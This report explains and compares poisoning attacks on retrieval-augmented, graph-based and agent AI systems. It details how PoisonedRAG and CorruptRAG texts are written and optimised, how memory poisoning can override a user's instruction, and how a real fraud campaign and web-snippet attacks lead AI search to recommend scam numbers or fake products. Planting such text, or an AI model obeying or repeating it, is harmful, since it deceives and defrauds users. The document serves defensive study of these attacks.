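# Poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented and graph-based AI systems compared

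## How retrieval and graph-based AI systems read outside text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from an outside collection when the question is asked. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a team at Facebook AI Research in 2020. Much of its appeal is that an operator can correct or extend the collection without retraining the model, but other people may be able to change the collection too. Poisoning means planting or altering text in a source that an AI system will later read. An attacker who manages this can change what the system says or does without changing the model.

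Besides collections of documents, many systems now read graphs of facts, descriptions of the tools they may use, notes saved from earlier conversations, and files of standing instructions. How an attack on any of these sources works depends mostly on how the text reaches the model, so this report explains that first.

### One question through a RAG system

Take an invented online shop whose support assistant runs on RAG. A customer asks how long she has to send back a faulty kettle.

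Long before she asks her question, software splits the shop's documents (the returns policy, manuals, old support tickets, perhaps customer reviews) into passages. Passage size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues explain, long passages obscure the central point and short ones can split an idea. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, designed so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The software stores each embedding in a database with a pointer to its passage.

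When the question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too. The retriever, the component that picks the stored passages closest to the question, then compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *p*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. If each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Doubling every number in a passage's embedding doesn't change its score, because the formula compares the embeddings' directions and ignores their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the formula is the same.

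The retriever keeps the *k* best passages, where *k* is a small number that the operator sets. Many systems combine this search with a keyword search, and many pass the candidates to a reranker, another model that compares each passage with the question more closely and decides the final order.

The similarity score does not take into account who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A stranger's product review ranks above the shop's own returns policy if the review's wording is closer to the question. An operator can add separate filters for source or date.

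Finally, the system copies the chosen passages and the customer's question into a prompt template and sends the result to the language model. This text is the model's context, all the text it is given for writing the answer. To affect the answer, a planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it, and must then outweigh both the genuine passages and what the model learned in training.

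### What GraphRAG adds

Ordinary RAG does badly when no single passage holds the answer. If the shop's manager asks what customers complained about most this year, the retriever can only return a handful of individual complaints. Edge, Trinh and colleagues built GraphRAG at Microsoft for such questions (*From Local to Global*, 2024). The name also refers to the general approach, in which a language model turns the documents into a graph of entities and relations, and the system retrieves from that graph. On collections of around a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), another language model judged GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive and more varied than those of ordinary RAG.

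Indexing begins with passages, as before. The language model goes through each one and lists the entities in it, such as people, places and organisations, and the relations between them, with a short description of each. It can also list claims, meaning factual statements about an entity, such as dates and events. Edge and colleagues illustrate the step with a made-up news item about NeoChip, a newly public chipmaker that a firm called Quantum Systems bought in 2016. The model produces an entity for each company and a relation stating that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded. No single sentence in the item states this, so the model inferred it from several, and the graph stores the model's wording rather than the journalist's.

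The system then merges duplicate entities and relations. The published version treats two mentions as the same entity if their names match exactly. When several passages yield the same relation, the system keeps one link and weights it by the number of repeats, and the language model condenses the collected descriptions into one. Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities, then divides those into smaller communities until no further split is possible. The language model writes a short summary of each community, drawing on the best-connected entities first. If a large community has too much material to fit, the model uses summaries of its smaller communities in place of the details.

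The system uses the community summaries to answer questions about the whole collection. It shuffles them, splits them into batches, and has the model write a partial answer from each batch and score its helpfulness from 0 to 100. It drops the partial answers that score zero, ranks the rest by score, and has the model write the final answer from as many as fit in its context. For narrow questions, a local search uses the smaller part of the data that closely matches the question, and can put original passages into the model's context alongside material from the graph. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* describes a hybrid in which the system compares the question with the community summaries, drafts a first answer and some follow-up questions, and runs those questions through a local search. Microsoft set this to run for two rounds.

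Converting text into a graph can both hinder and help an attacker. A local search can still bring a planted sentence to the model word for word. To influence an answer built from the community summaries, however, the sentence must first be extracted, and a sentence about something the system isn't set to extract may never enter the graph. If it is extracted, it can be merged into an entity's description and then into a summary that doesn't show who wrote it. Deleting the original document doesn't by itself correct a summary the model has already written from it.

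### What else an agent reads

An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, over several steps. Suppose the shop upgrades its assistant so that it can issue refunds and send emails. The model needs information about which tools exist and how to call them, which it gets from written descriptions. Many applications get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. The person who publishes a tool usually writes its description.

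Agents often also have persistent memory, which consists of notes saved in one session and read in later ones. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions to the model and takes priority over all of this text. Coding agents also load instruction files, which are text files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and treat them as standing instructions.

Who can write to these sources varies a great deal. The most open route is probably through everyday applications. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, points out that any public-facing application that accepts text could be a way in, including email, shared drives and service-desk ticketing systems. If an organization indexes the complaints it receives, an attacker can add text to its collection by submitting a complaint, without breaking into its systems.

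| Layer | Who can write to it | When the system reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and comments | Any web author; anyone who can post a comment | When the assistant searches or browses |
| Document collection | Document contributors; people whose emails or tickets the system indexes | When a question matches a passage |
| Knowledge graph | The same people, by way of their documents; anyone with access to the database | When a question touches the entity or its community |
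| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | While the tool is connected |
| Persistent memory | An ordinary user, in conversation; an outsider whose text the agent saves | In later sessions |
| System prompt and instruction files | The operator; anyone with write access to the repository or disk | Usually at the start of a session |

The lower rows of the table are harder to access, and their text carries more authority. However, an agent that can save notes or edit files may copy part of a web page into its own memory or instructions, which puts the web author's text in the lower rows even though the author has no access to them.

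### Why information can act as an order

A language model receives the system prompt, tool descriptions, saved notes, fetched passages and the customer's question as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's and the user's words priority over the rest. Training makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A conventional database can receive commands and data through separate channels, so the data never runs as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives both through one channel, so it can only use wording and position to determine whether an instruction is meant for it, and the attacker chooses the wording. Attackers can also try to forge the markers, and MITRE has a separate entry for the technique of finding out which characters a system uses to separate fetched text from the user's prompt.

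A rule against following any instructions in fetched text would prevent agents from doing some tasks that users want done. For example, a user who asks an agent to set up a printer according to the manual wants it to follow the manual's instructions. The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one task and an attack in another, depending on what the user intended, so an agent can't tell which it is from the sentence alone.

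Filters that check only the user's prompt often miss these attacks because the query itself can look harmless, according to *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With agents, the confusion can extend to actions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MCFA, in which a prominent enough memory overrides the user's explicit instruction and determines which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments.

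An attacker who only wants the system to give a wrong answer doesn't need to plant instructions in the text. A review that states a false returns period contains no instructions, so even a perfect instruction detector would let it through.

### Poisoning, training data and prompt injection

In its older sense, "poisoning" means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Training-data poisoning changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the damage, and deleting the bad examples afterwards does not undo it. Run-time poisoning leaves the weights unchanged and lasts as long as the planted text stays where the system reads it. Below, "poisoning" means the run-time kind unless training data is mentioned explicitly.

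That makes run-time poisoning easier to clean up in principle, because operators can find the text and delete it, but the system may already have made other things from it. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) on agents that distil new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every skill descended from them recovered more, though still not all of it, and required perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which, which real operators don't have.

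Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. (MITRE's definition also includes orders that the attacker types in directly as a user.) The term describes what the model does with a text, while "poisoning" describes where the attacker put it, so an attack can be both or only one. If the customer pastes an email into the chat and the assistant obeys a line hidden in it, that is injection without a poisoned source, and the line doesn't carry over to a new conversation. If the same line is in a review that the shop has indexed, the attack is both, and it can work again on the next customer. This difference matters for defence because, according to Lin and colleagues, existing protections against injection and corrupted retrieval mostly operate within one session or one retrieval, and a text saved today for use next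 month gets past that kind of check.

How far an attack reaches into the system's own orders is its *instruction status*, which has three grades:

- **Data only.** The instructions stay untouched. Somebody posts a review with a false returns period, and the shop's assistant repeats it as fact.
- **Injected instruction.** The model follows the attacker's text as an order, but the stored instructions remain as they were. The review asks AI assistants to give out a certain phone number, and the assistant does so in conversations where it fetches that review.
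- **Changed instructions.** The attacker's text sits where the system loads its standing orders. Somebody with access to the shop's server adds the phone number to the assistant's instruction file, and every new conversation starts from it.

Memories are harder to grade because a saved note can hold either a fact or a standing instruction. Its grade depends on which it holds and on how the product loads it.

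### How others divide the field

Recent surveys classify the same attacks differently. Mu and colleagues sort them by whether they target the database, the retriever or the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer. They group planted falsehoods and instructions under the database because both enter there. Data poisoning is the largest topic in the literature they chart, at 28.4 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for general defence frameworks.

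Xu and colleagues divide attacks among four surfaces: poisoning of the knowledge before retrieval, manipulation of the retrieval itself, exploitation of the model's context once the text has been retrieved, and theft of private knowledge. Planted instructions belong mainly to the third. Xu and colleagues also classify attacks by whether they damage the system's integrity, availability or confidentiality, and by what the attacker knows about the questions, which is more useful for judging results. Most published attacks target a question the attacker knows in advance. A real attacker more likely wants favourable answers to every question about a product, without knowing how customers will phrase them. Xu and colleagues consider this the realistic case and find few attacks tested on it and hardly any defences, which is a reason for caution about high success rates on fixed lists of questions.

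Xu and colleagues also treat an agent's memory as one more store that an attacker can poison. Lin and colleagues think this leaves out too much. They argue that memory changes the problem because entries persist across sessions, many slightly biased entries can shift an agent's behaviour before any single one looks suspicious, and contamination spreads between agents that share a store. They follow a memory through six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and forgetting or rollback. The scheme of Xu and colleagues seems enough for static documents, but the six phases capture more of the problem when the agent writes the entries itself, since a poisoned entry can cause harm weeks after it is planted.

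MITRE's catalogue is the most practical and the widest of these schemes. Its July 2026 release has separate entries for RAG poisoning, poisoning of an agent's context (with memory as a sub-entry), poisoned tools and changes to an agent's configuration. The RAG entry covers both false information and injected orders, so classifying an attack as RAG poisoning does not show whether it contains instructions. Some of the boundaries between entries depend on who owns the source. MITRE files the same malicious paragraph under one heading if it is in a database the victim controls, under another if the agent finds it on the attacker's website, and under a third if a tool is designed to return it.

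OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a page on tool poisoning in MCP. MITRE cites the page for both poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned tool results.

### How much evidence there is

Since late 2025 MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence behind it, using three grades defined in the catalogue's change log, *Updates* (2025). A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system, and Realized if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, RAG poisoning, memory poisoning, configuration changes and indirect prompt injection are all graded Demonstrated. Tool poisoning is graded Realized, but only one of its three forms has that grade. That form is hidden behaviour in a tool's program code, which differs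 from the attacks discussed here because it does its damage without the model following any planted text. Poisoned tool descriptions are graded Demonstrated.

Realized also covers a good deal of ground, from an attempt to a loss. Four *evidence levels* keep these apart:

1. **Laboratory test.** A university team builds a copy of the shop's assistant, plants five false passages and counts how many answers change.
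2. **Researchers' demonstration on a live product.** A researcher posts a harmless false review on the real site, and the real assistant repeats it.
3. **Attempts by others observed in use.** A security firm finds reviews on forty shops' sites that carry orders for AI assistants, with no sign of whether any assistant obeyed.
4. **Reported harm to users.** A customer rings the number that the assistant gave her and loses money to a fraudster.

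A higher level does not always mean a more effective attack. All forty reviews in the third example may have failed, while the laboratory team knows exactly how often its five passages worked. Laboratory papers usually report this as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, but the definition of success varies between papers. One may count any answer that contains the attacker's false claim, while another may count only runs in which an agent completes the attacker's action. The second definition will normally give a lower rate for the same attack.

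## PoisonedRAG and false documents in a knowledge base

An attacker who can add documents to a RAG system's collection can try to make the system give wrong answers by adding false documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out how to write these documents so that a chosen question gets a chosen answer, and later papers use this attack as a benchmark for their own attacks and defences. The planted texts contain false statements but no instructions, so the instruction status is *data only*. The evidence level is *laboratory test* because all the results come from systems that researchers set up themselves.

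In one of their examples, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook". She can add a few short texts to the collection, but she can't read what is already in it or send questions to the language model. For target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ with chosen answers $R_1,\dots,R_M$, she wants the set of planted texts $\Gamma$ that maximises the share of questions answered her way:

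$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the clean collection, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of $k$ passages that the retriever picks from the clean and planted texts together, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. The attacker can't solve this problem directly without access to the language model, so Zou and colleagues break it into two conditions that each planted text must meet.

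### Two conditions and two parts

The retrieval condition requires the retriever to pick the planted text for the target question, and the generation condition requires that text to lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues test the generation condition by giving a model only the planted text, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer, while a convincing false article might not resemble the question enough to be retrieved. Each planted text $P$ therefore has two parts joined end to end, $P = S \oplus I$, where $S$ gets the text retrieved and $I$ contains the false information.

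The attacker produces $I$ by having her own language model write about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. She then checks that a model reading those words gives that answer, and tries again if it doesn't. With GPT-4, this took one to three queries per text on average. For the OpenAI question, GPT-4 wrote a short news item announcing that Cook had joined the company as chief executive.

How she produces $S$ depends on what she knows about the retriever. In the black-box version she knows nothing about it and uses the target question itself as $S$, since no text is more similar to a question than the question. In the white-box version she has the retriever's parameters, perhaps because the operator uses a publicly available one. She starts from the question and changes it step by step to raise the similarity score:

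$$S=\underset{S'}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

In the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker knows the retriever, including the functions $f_Q$ and $f_T$ that convert questions and texts into embeddings, and uses them to optimise the false text. AgentPoison, an attack on agents, relies on similar optimisation. Knowing the retriever made little difference, and on some datasets the white-box version did slightly worse than the black-box one. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimisation sometimes garbles the text, and that starting with the plain question, as the black-box version does, helps convince the model.

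### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, each with its own collection of passages. Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, comes with 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. From each set they drew 100 questions with short factual answers, ten per run, and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

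With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack had an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG also reports a manual check of the Natural Questions replies, which gave an ASR of 98% for PaLM 2 and lowered GPT-4's from 97% to 92%. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly.

Five texts are only about 0.0002% of the collection, but the result is less surprising than that percentage suggests, because the model receives only the five passages that the retriever picks, and the attacker planted five. On average, planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages, so for most questions the model received no genuine ones. When the retriever fetched 50 passages instead, about a tenth of them were planted, and success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for such a small share.

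PoisonedRAG tested the two parts of its malicious text separately. On Natural Questions, the question alone reached the model every time but produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases, while the false passage alone produced it in 69%. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone produced it in 100% of cases, so an attacker there could have left out the question and written only something false about the right subject.

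The attack plants five texts per question, so ten questions need 50 texts, or 0.002% of the Natural Questions collection, and 1,000 questions need 5,000, or 0.19%. At the measured average of 1.62 queries per text, writing 5,000 texts takes only about 8,100 calls to GPT-4. The white-box version adds 26 seconds per text, or about a day and a half in total if the attacker makes them one after another. Getting 5,000 texts into somebody else's collection without anyone noticing is harder than writing them.

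The attack also has little effect on questions the attacker didn't target. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the black-box texts changed none of the answers and the white-box texts changed 0.4%. This makes the attack harder to notice, but it also means the attacker can't corrupt a whole subject by planting a few texts about it.

### CorruptRAG and the single planted text

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that if the attack only works when planted texts make up most of the retrieved results, it requires many texts and is fairly conspicuous. The paper proposes CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question. Attacking 1,000 questions would take 1,000 texts, or 0.04% of the same collection.

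CorruptRAG plants a single text, which may be retrieved alongside up to four genuine passages, so the text is written to discredit them. In the AS variant, it begins with the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then claims that sources giving the correct answer are out of date and presents the false answer as current. In the AK variant, a language model rewrites this claim as ordinary informative prose, with the aim of affecting related questions too.

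Zhang and colleagues measured the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer when each attack could plant only one text. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the share was 97% for the AS variant, 95% for AK and 69% for PoisonedRAG. With the larger GPT-4o, the figures were 89%, 85% and 52%.

CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer so that she can discredit it. The paper suggests that she ask the system beforehand. That works for a public chatbot but not for a company's internal one, although she can often look up a factual answer elsewhere.

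It is less clear whether CorruptRAG's texts count as instructions, because telling a model that other sources are outdated comes close to telling it to ignore them. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to detect injected instructions, it caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts. They conclude that the texts don't function as instructions, though a poor detector would give the same result. Still, the planted text only makes claims about which answer is current, and it could mislead a reader who isn't following any instructions in it, so *data only* seems the right grade.

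### What happens when the collection holds more correct answers

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), a largely overlapping team, then compared 13 attacks under the same conditions. They used GPT-4o-mini both to answer the questions and to judge whether each answer matched the attacker's. They excluded any question for which the system gave the attacker's answer without an attack.

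In the benchmark, PoisonedRAG had a 62% success rate on Natural Questions, well below the original 97%. Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly because it used PaLM 2, which is no longer available. Much of the gap seems to come from the model that writes the false passages. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to save money, and it often failed to produce a passage that worked. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, the success rate rose to 84%.

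The team then added correct texts to the collection, either 5 or 30 for each target question:

| Attack on Natural Questions | Original collection | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The added texts pushed the planted ones out of the results, cutting PoisonedRAG's share of the five places from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. CorruptRAG's AK variant held up best because each of its texts has more influence on the answer. (The paper's introduction names AS as the best, but its results show AK.) However, these figures aren't for CorruptRAG's single text, since its planted texts filled all five places on HotpotQA and one text can fill only one.

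It is doubtful that this defense would work as well on a real collection. Each added text began with the exact target question, a technique borrowed from the attack, and the defenders knew which questions the attacker had chosen. An operator without that knowledge would have to write extra texts for every question that matters. The results also depended on the similarity measure. After five added texts, the AS variant's success was about 14% with cosine similarity, which the benchmark used, but 46% with the dot product, which also takes an embedding's length into account. This may partly explain why the CorruptRAG paper, which used the dot product, reports a much smaller effect on AS from adding correct texts. In that paper, AS's success fell only from 97% to 80%, while PoisonedRAG's fell from 69% to 14%.

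More elaborate RAG designs gave less protection than extra documents did. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these designs on the original Natural Questions collection, and PoisonedRAG's success rate was between 48% and 70% on five of them and 11% on the sixth, FLARE. In FLARE, the model first drafts an answer without searching the collection, and searches only if its confidence in the draft is low. When it doesn't search, planted texts can't affect the answer, but genuine documents can't improve it either. FLARE answered 65% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 82% for the ordinary system with no attack.

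PoisonedRAG also does worse against GraphRAG. Its success rate against ordinary RAG ranged from 54% to 76% across ten language models. The newest of those models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

### Defences for document collections

Zhang and colleagues also ran seven defences against every attack. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG-AK success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
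|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 83% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts with unnatural wording | 60% | 89% | 27% |
| Norm filter | Removes texts with unusually long embeddings | 61% | 89% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages support its answer | 57% | 62% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model combine the passages with its own knowledge | 58% | 69% | 39% |
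| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Groups the passages and removes suspicious ones, then lets the model draw on its own knowledge | 5% | 4% | 68% |

Paraphrasing the question is meant to keep it from matching the copy in the planted text. This mostly fails because a reworded question still means the same thing, and embeddings capture meaning. In the original experiments by Zou and colleagues, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%.

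Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is good at catching gibberish, but PoisonedRAG's black-box texts consist of an ordinary question and fluent prose from GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most of these texts also removed a large share of the clean ones. They also tried deleting exact duplicates, which had no effect because GPT-4 words each false passage differently.

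RobustRAG is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof of how much damage a limited number of planted passages can do. It cut the attack's success rate by half or more. But it combines answers from separate passages, which works best when most of the passages are genuine, and here the attacker had written nearly all of them.

TrustRAG stopped almost every attack, but its filter often removed all the retrieved passages, even when all of them were genuine. In most settings, accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than in an ordinary system that was not under attack. When no passages remain, the model answers from what it learned in training. That works tolerably for questions about Wikipedia facts, which were probably in its training data. The online shop's assistant was not trained on the returns policy, so a filter like this could leave it without the information it needs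 to answer.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) leaves the passages unchanged and looks for signs of poisoning inside the model. It records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, at the last token before it starts to answer. It trains a small neural network on labelled examples to place activations from correct answers close together and far from those behind poisoned answers. A new answer gets the label of the stored example it most resembles. On Natural Questions, this caught at least 98% of poisoned answers with each of five models and wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.9% of correct ones.

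These figures are much better than those of the text filters, but the method needs access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model through an API usually doesn't have. Tan and colleagues tested it only on open models with at most 13 billion parameters. They trained the detector on correct answers drawn from accurate passages and the attacker's answers drawn from planted ones. An unintentional mistake fits neither group, so it is hard to know how the detector would label it. False alarms could also be a problem. If one answer in 10,000 were poisoned, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms for each poisoned answer.

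Where no filter looks for instructions, an attacker might do better to plant instructions instead of falsehoods, but the two teams' results conflict. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues succeeded 62% of the time by planting instructions to give the false answer, compared with 97% for planted falsehoods. In the benchmark, planted instructions succeeded 94% of the time and falsehoods 62%. One likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark's instructions reached the model more often, making up 91% of the retrieved texts compared with 73% in the earlier test.

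None of the seven defences in the benchmark checks who wrote a text or restricts who may add one. An operator can do both without having to spot falsehoods from their wording.

### How realistic the attacker is

All of these tests assume that the attacker knows the question, though the paraphrasing results show that she doesn't need the exact wording. In a five-turn chat where the last question depended on earlier turns and the system reworded it before searching, PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 44%, and CorruptRAG-AK's fell from 88% to 48%. Real customers' questions are also harder to predict than short factual ones. An attacker who wants favorable answers to every question about a product, the case Xu and colleagues consider realistic, would have to guess many questions and plant texts for each.

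The assumption that an attacker can add documents is harder to judge because it depends on the collection. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. They also attacked a chatbot built on 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items. But they added the planted texts to their own copy, where no volunteer editor could remove them, and made each text a separate entry. On a real page, a planted sentence would usually end up in the same passage as the sentences around it, which would probably weaken its match with the question.

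An attacker can plant text more easily in the online shop than in Wikipedia, because a customer review can become its own passage and other customers can't edit it. An assistant that searches the live web is even more exposed, since the attacker can publish the page herself. To plant text in a hospital's internal guidelines, she would need to be on the staff or have a staff member's login.

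## Fake web pages and comments in AI search

An assistant that searches the live web works from the pages or extracts a search engine returns. Anyone can publish a page, but getting the assistant to read it is harder. PoisonedRAG could get a text retrieved by copying the question into it. A search engine, however, ranks millions of competing pages on much more than wording, using rules the attacker can't inspect.

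An attacker can publish the same falsehood on so many sites that the search system retrieves some of the copies, which is how a fraud campaign known as Dark Sourcery seems to work. The attacker can also add a line to a page that already ranks well, an approach that researchers at Cornell Tech have measured under the name Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). Neither method relies on giving the model instructions, so the instruction status is *data only*.

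### Dark Sourcery

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for an airline's phone number. The chatbot searches the web, finds a number that a fraudster has posted, and presents it as the airline's. The traveller calls it and reaches someone who sounds like customer support.

In September 2026 a security company, Vigilance Security, described a campaign built on this idea. According to the Italian site ilSoftware.it, the attackers spread forged posts, PDFs, reviews and support pages containing contact details that they control. One forgery offered help with HP printers. Others impersonated airlines, banks and travel sites, including Lufthansa, Bank of America and Airbnb. Ariel Simon, the company's vice-president of research, told the trade publication Dark Reading that the attackers combine sites that seem authoritative, such as those of universities and public institutions, with forums, social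 networks and reviews.

The mixture matters because repeated information can look independently confirmed. The Serbian news site Kurir, in *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts, login links or software updates. It adds that AI search is more likely to find a contact number and rate it as relevant if it is posted in several places. An assistant that compares sources may therefore find several that agree, even though the same gang wrote them all.

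A detection system built by Vigilance Security's researchers has so far picked up active attacks on 374 well-known brands, according to Globes in *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). This is the vendor's own figure, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. It counts the brands that attackers have targeted and doesn't show for how many of them an assistant repeated a false number. ilSoftware.it also cautions that the figure is not an independent census and that the campaign's overall size is unknown.

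Globes reports that attackers contaminate the sources used by ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results), but gives no figure for how often any of these systems passed on a false number.

The evidence of harm is also thin. Kurir reports that the researchers called some of the numbers and reached people who offered help with a booking or a bank account, after which the conversation could turn to payment card details. Globes describes a somewhat different fraud, in which a professional-sounding call centre offers to do what the caller wants and charges far more than the official price. The test calls are good evidence of what callers encounter, but investigators made them, so they don't show harm to ordinary users. ilSoftware.it cites another outlet, GIGAZINE, which mentions reports of payment data being stolen after people contacted false numbers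 supplied by AI systems. Because no victim or sum is given, this only weakly supports *reported harm to users*, and *attempts by others observed in use* is the safer grade for the campaign.

Some support for the basic mechanism comes from outside the security industry. According to *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer*, an article in the Swedish Dagens PS, The Washington Post and Digital Trends both found cases where Google's AI summaries displayed phone numbers that didn't belong to the company in question. Fraudsters had left the numbers on fake pages and in comment fields. People who call such numbers often end up installing genuine remote-control software, which no antivirus program flags. Swedish operators have had to block scam calls from hijacked numbers since August 2026, but this doesn't protect victims who dial the number themselves.

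### How WARP chooses a page

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches for a single question and write a long report with cited sources. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of CorruptRAG.) The agent writes new searches each time, so an attacker can't predict them. The attacker may not need to, because different searches on one subject keep returning the same pages, and anyone can add to some of them.

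The team ran 176 questions through three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, antivirus software and where to have brunch. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the links the agents retrieved led to eight platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Reddit supplied more than half of these links for every agent.

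To find the useful pages, Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence. For a page $u$, an agent $A$ and a set $Q$ of related questions, it is

$$\rho_A(u;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[u\in R_A(q)\big]$$

where $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question $q$. A Reddit thread that turns up for 8 of 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.5. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic, which gives that video the maximum score of 1. Advice on weight-loss supplements was much less repetitive. There, no agent had more than one user-generated page that came up for two or more questions, perhaps because health authorities' sites fill the results.

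An attacker would type related questions into an ordinary search engine, note which editable pages recur, and post a short text that suits the whole topic. The experiment gave the attacker slightly more help, because the team chose its pages from logs of the agents' searches. Anyone can produce such logs for an open agent by running it, but a commercial product shows only the sources it cites.

### Thirteen words in a search result

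The team's software, GEOSTORM, sits between the agent and the search service. It adds the planted text to the chosen page's search result before the agent reads it, so the team never posted anything. It does this only if the search returns that page.

In the main test, each result was a snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. The planted text added about 13 words praising something that doesn't exist, such as Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin. When the text was attached to a Reddit result, Co-STORM recommended the restaurant alongside real ones and cited the thread.

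| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the altered page reached the agent | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Reports naming the fictional product, once the page had reached the agent | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports naming it, out of all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% is the middle row. The results show that this range refers to reports that mention the product, although the abstract describes them as reports that cite the planted text. Multiplying the first two rows gives the third, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. Altering three pages per topic raised the middle row to between 42% and 62% and also led the agent to encounter the planted text more often.

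Some products were easier to promote than others. Once the page had reached the agent, a fictional roadside-assistance service appeared in 67% of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's, while a fictional cryptocurrency appeared in 30% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model is more cautious about an unknown coin. The agents' designs also matter, because Co-STORM puts every snippet it receives into its notes, while OmniThink keeps only the three extracts closest in meaning to each section of its report. Longer text helped up to a point. On the Comcast questions, 8 words rarely got a mention, but 21 words got one from Co-STORM every time.

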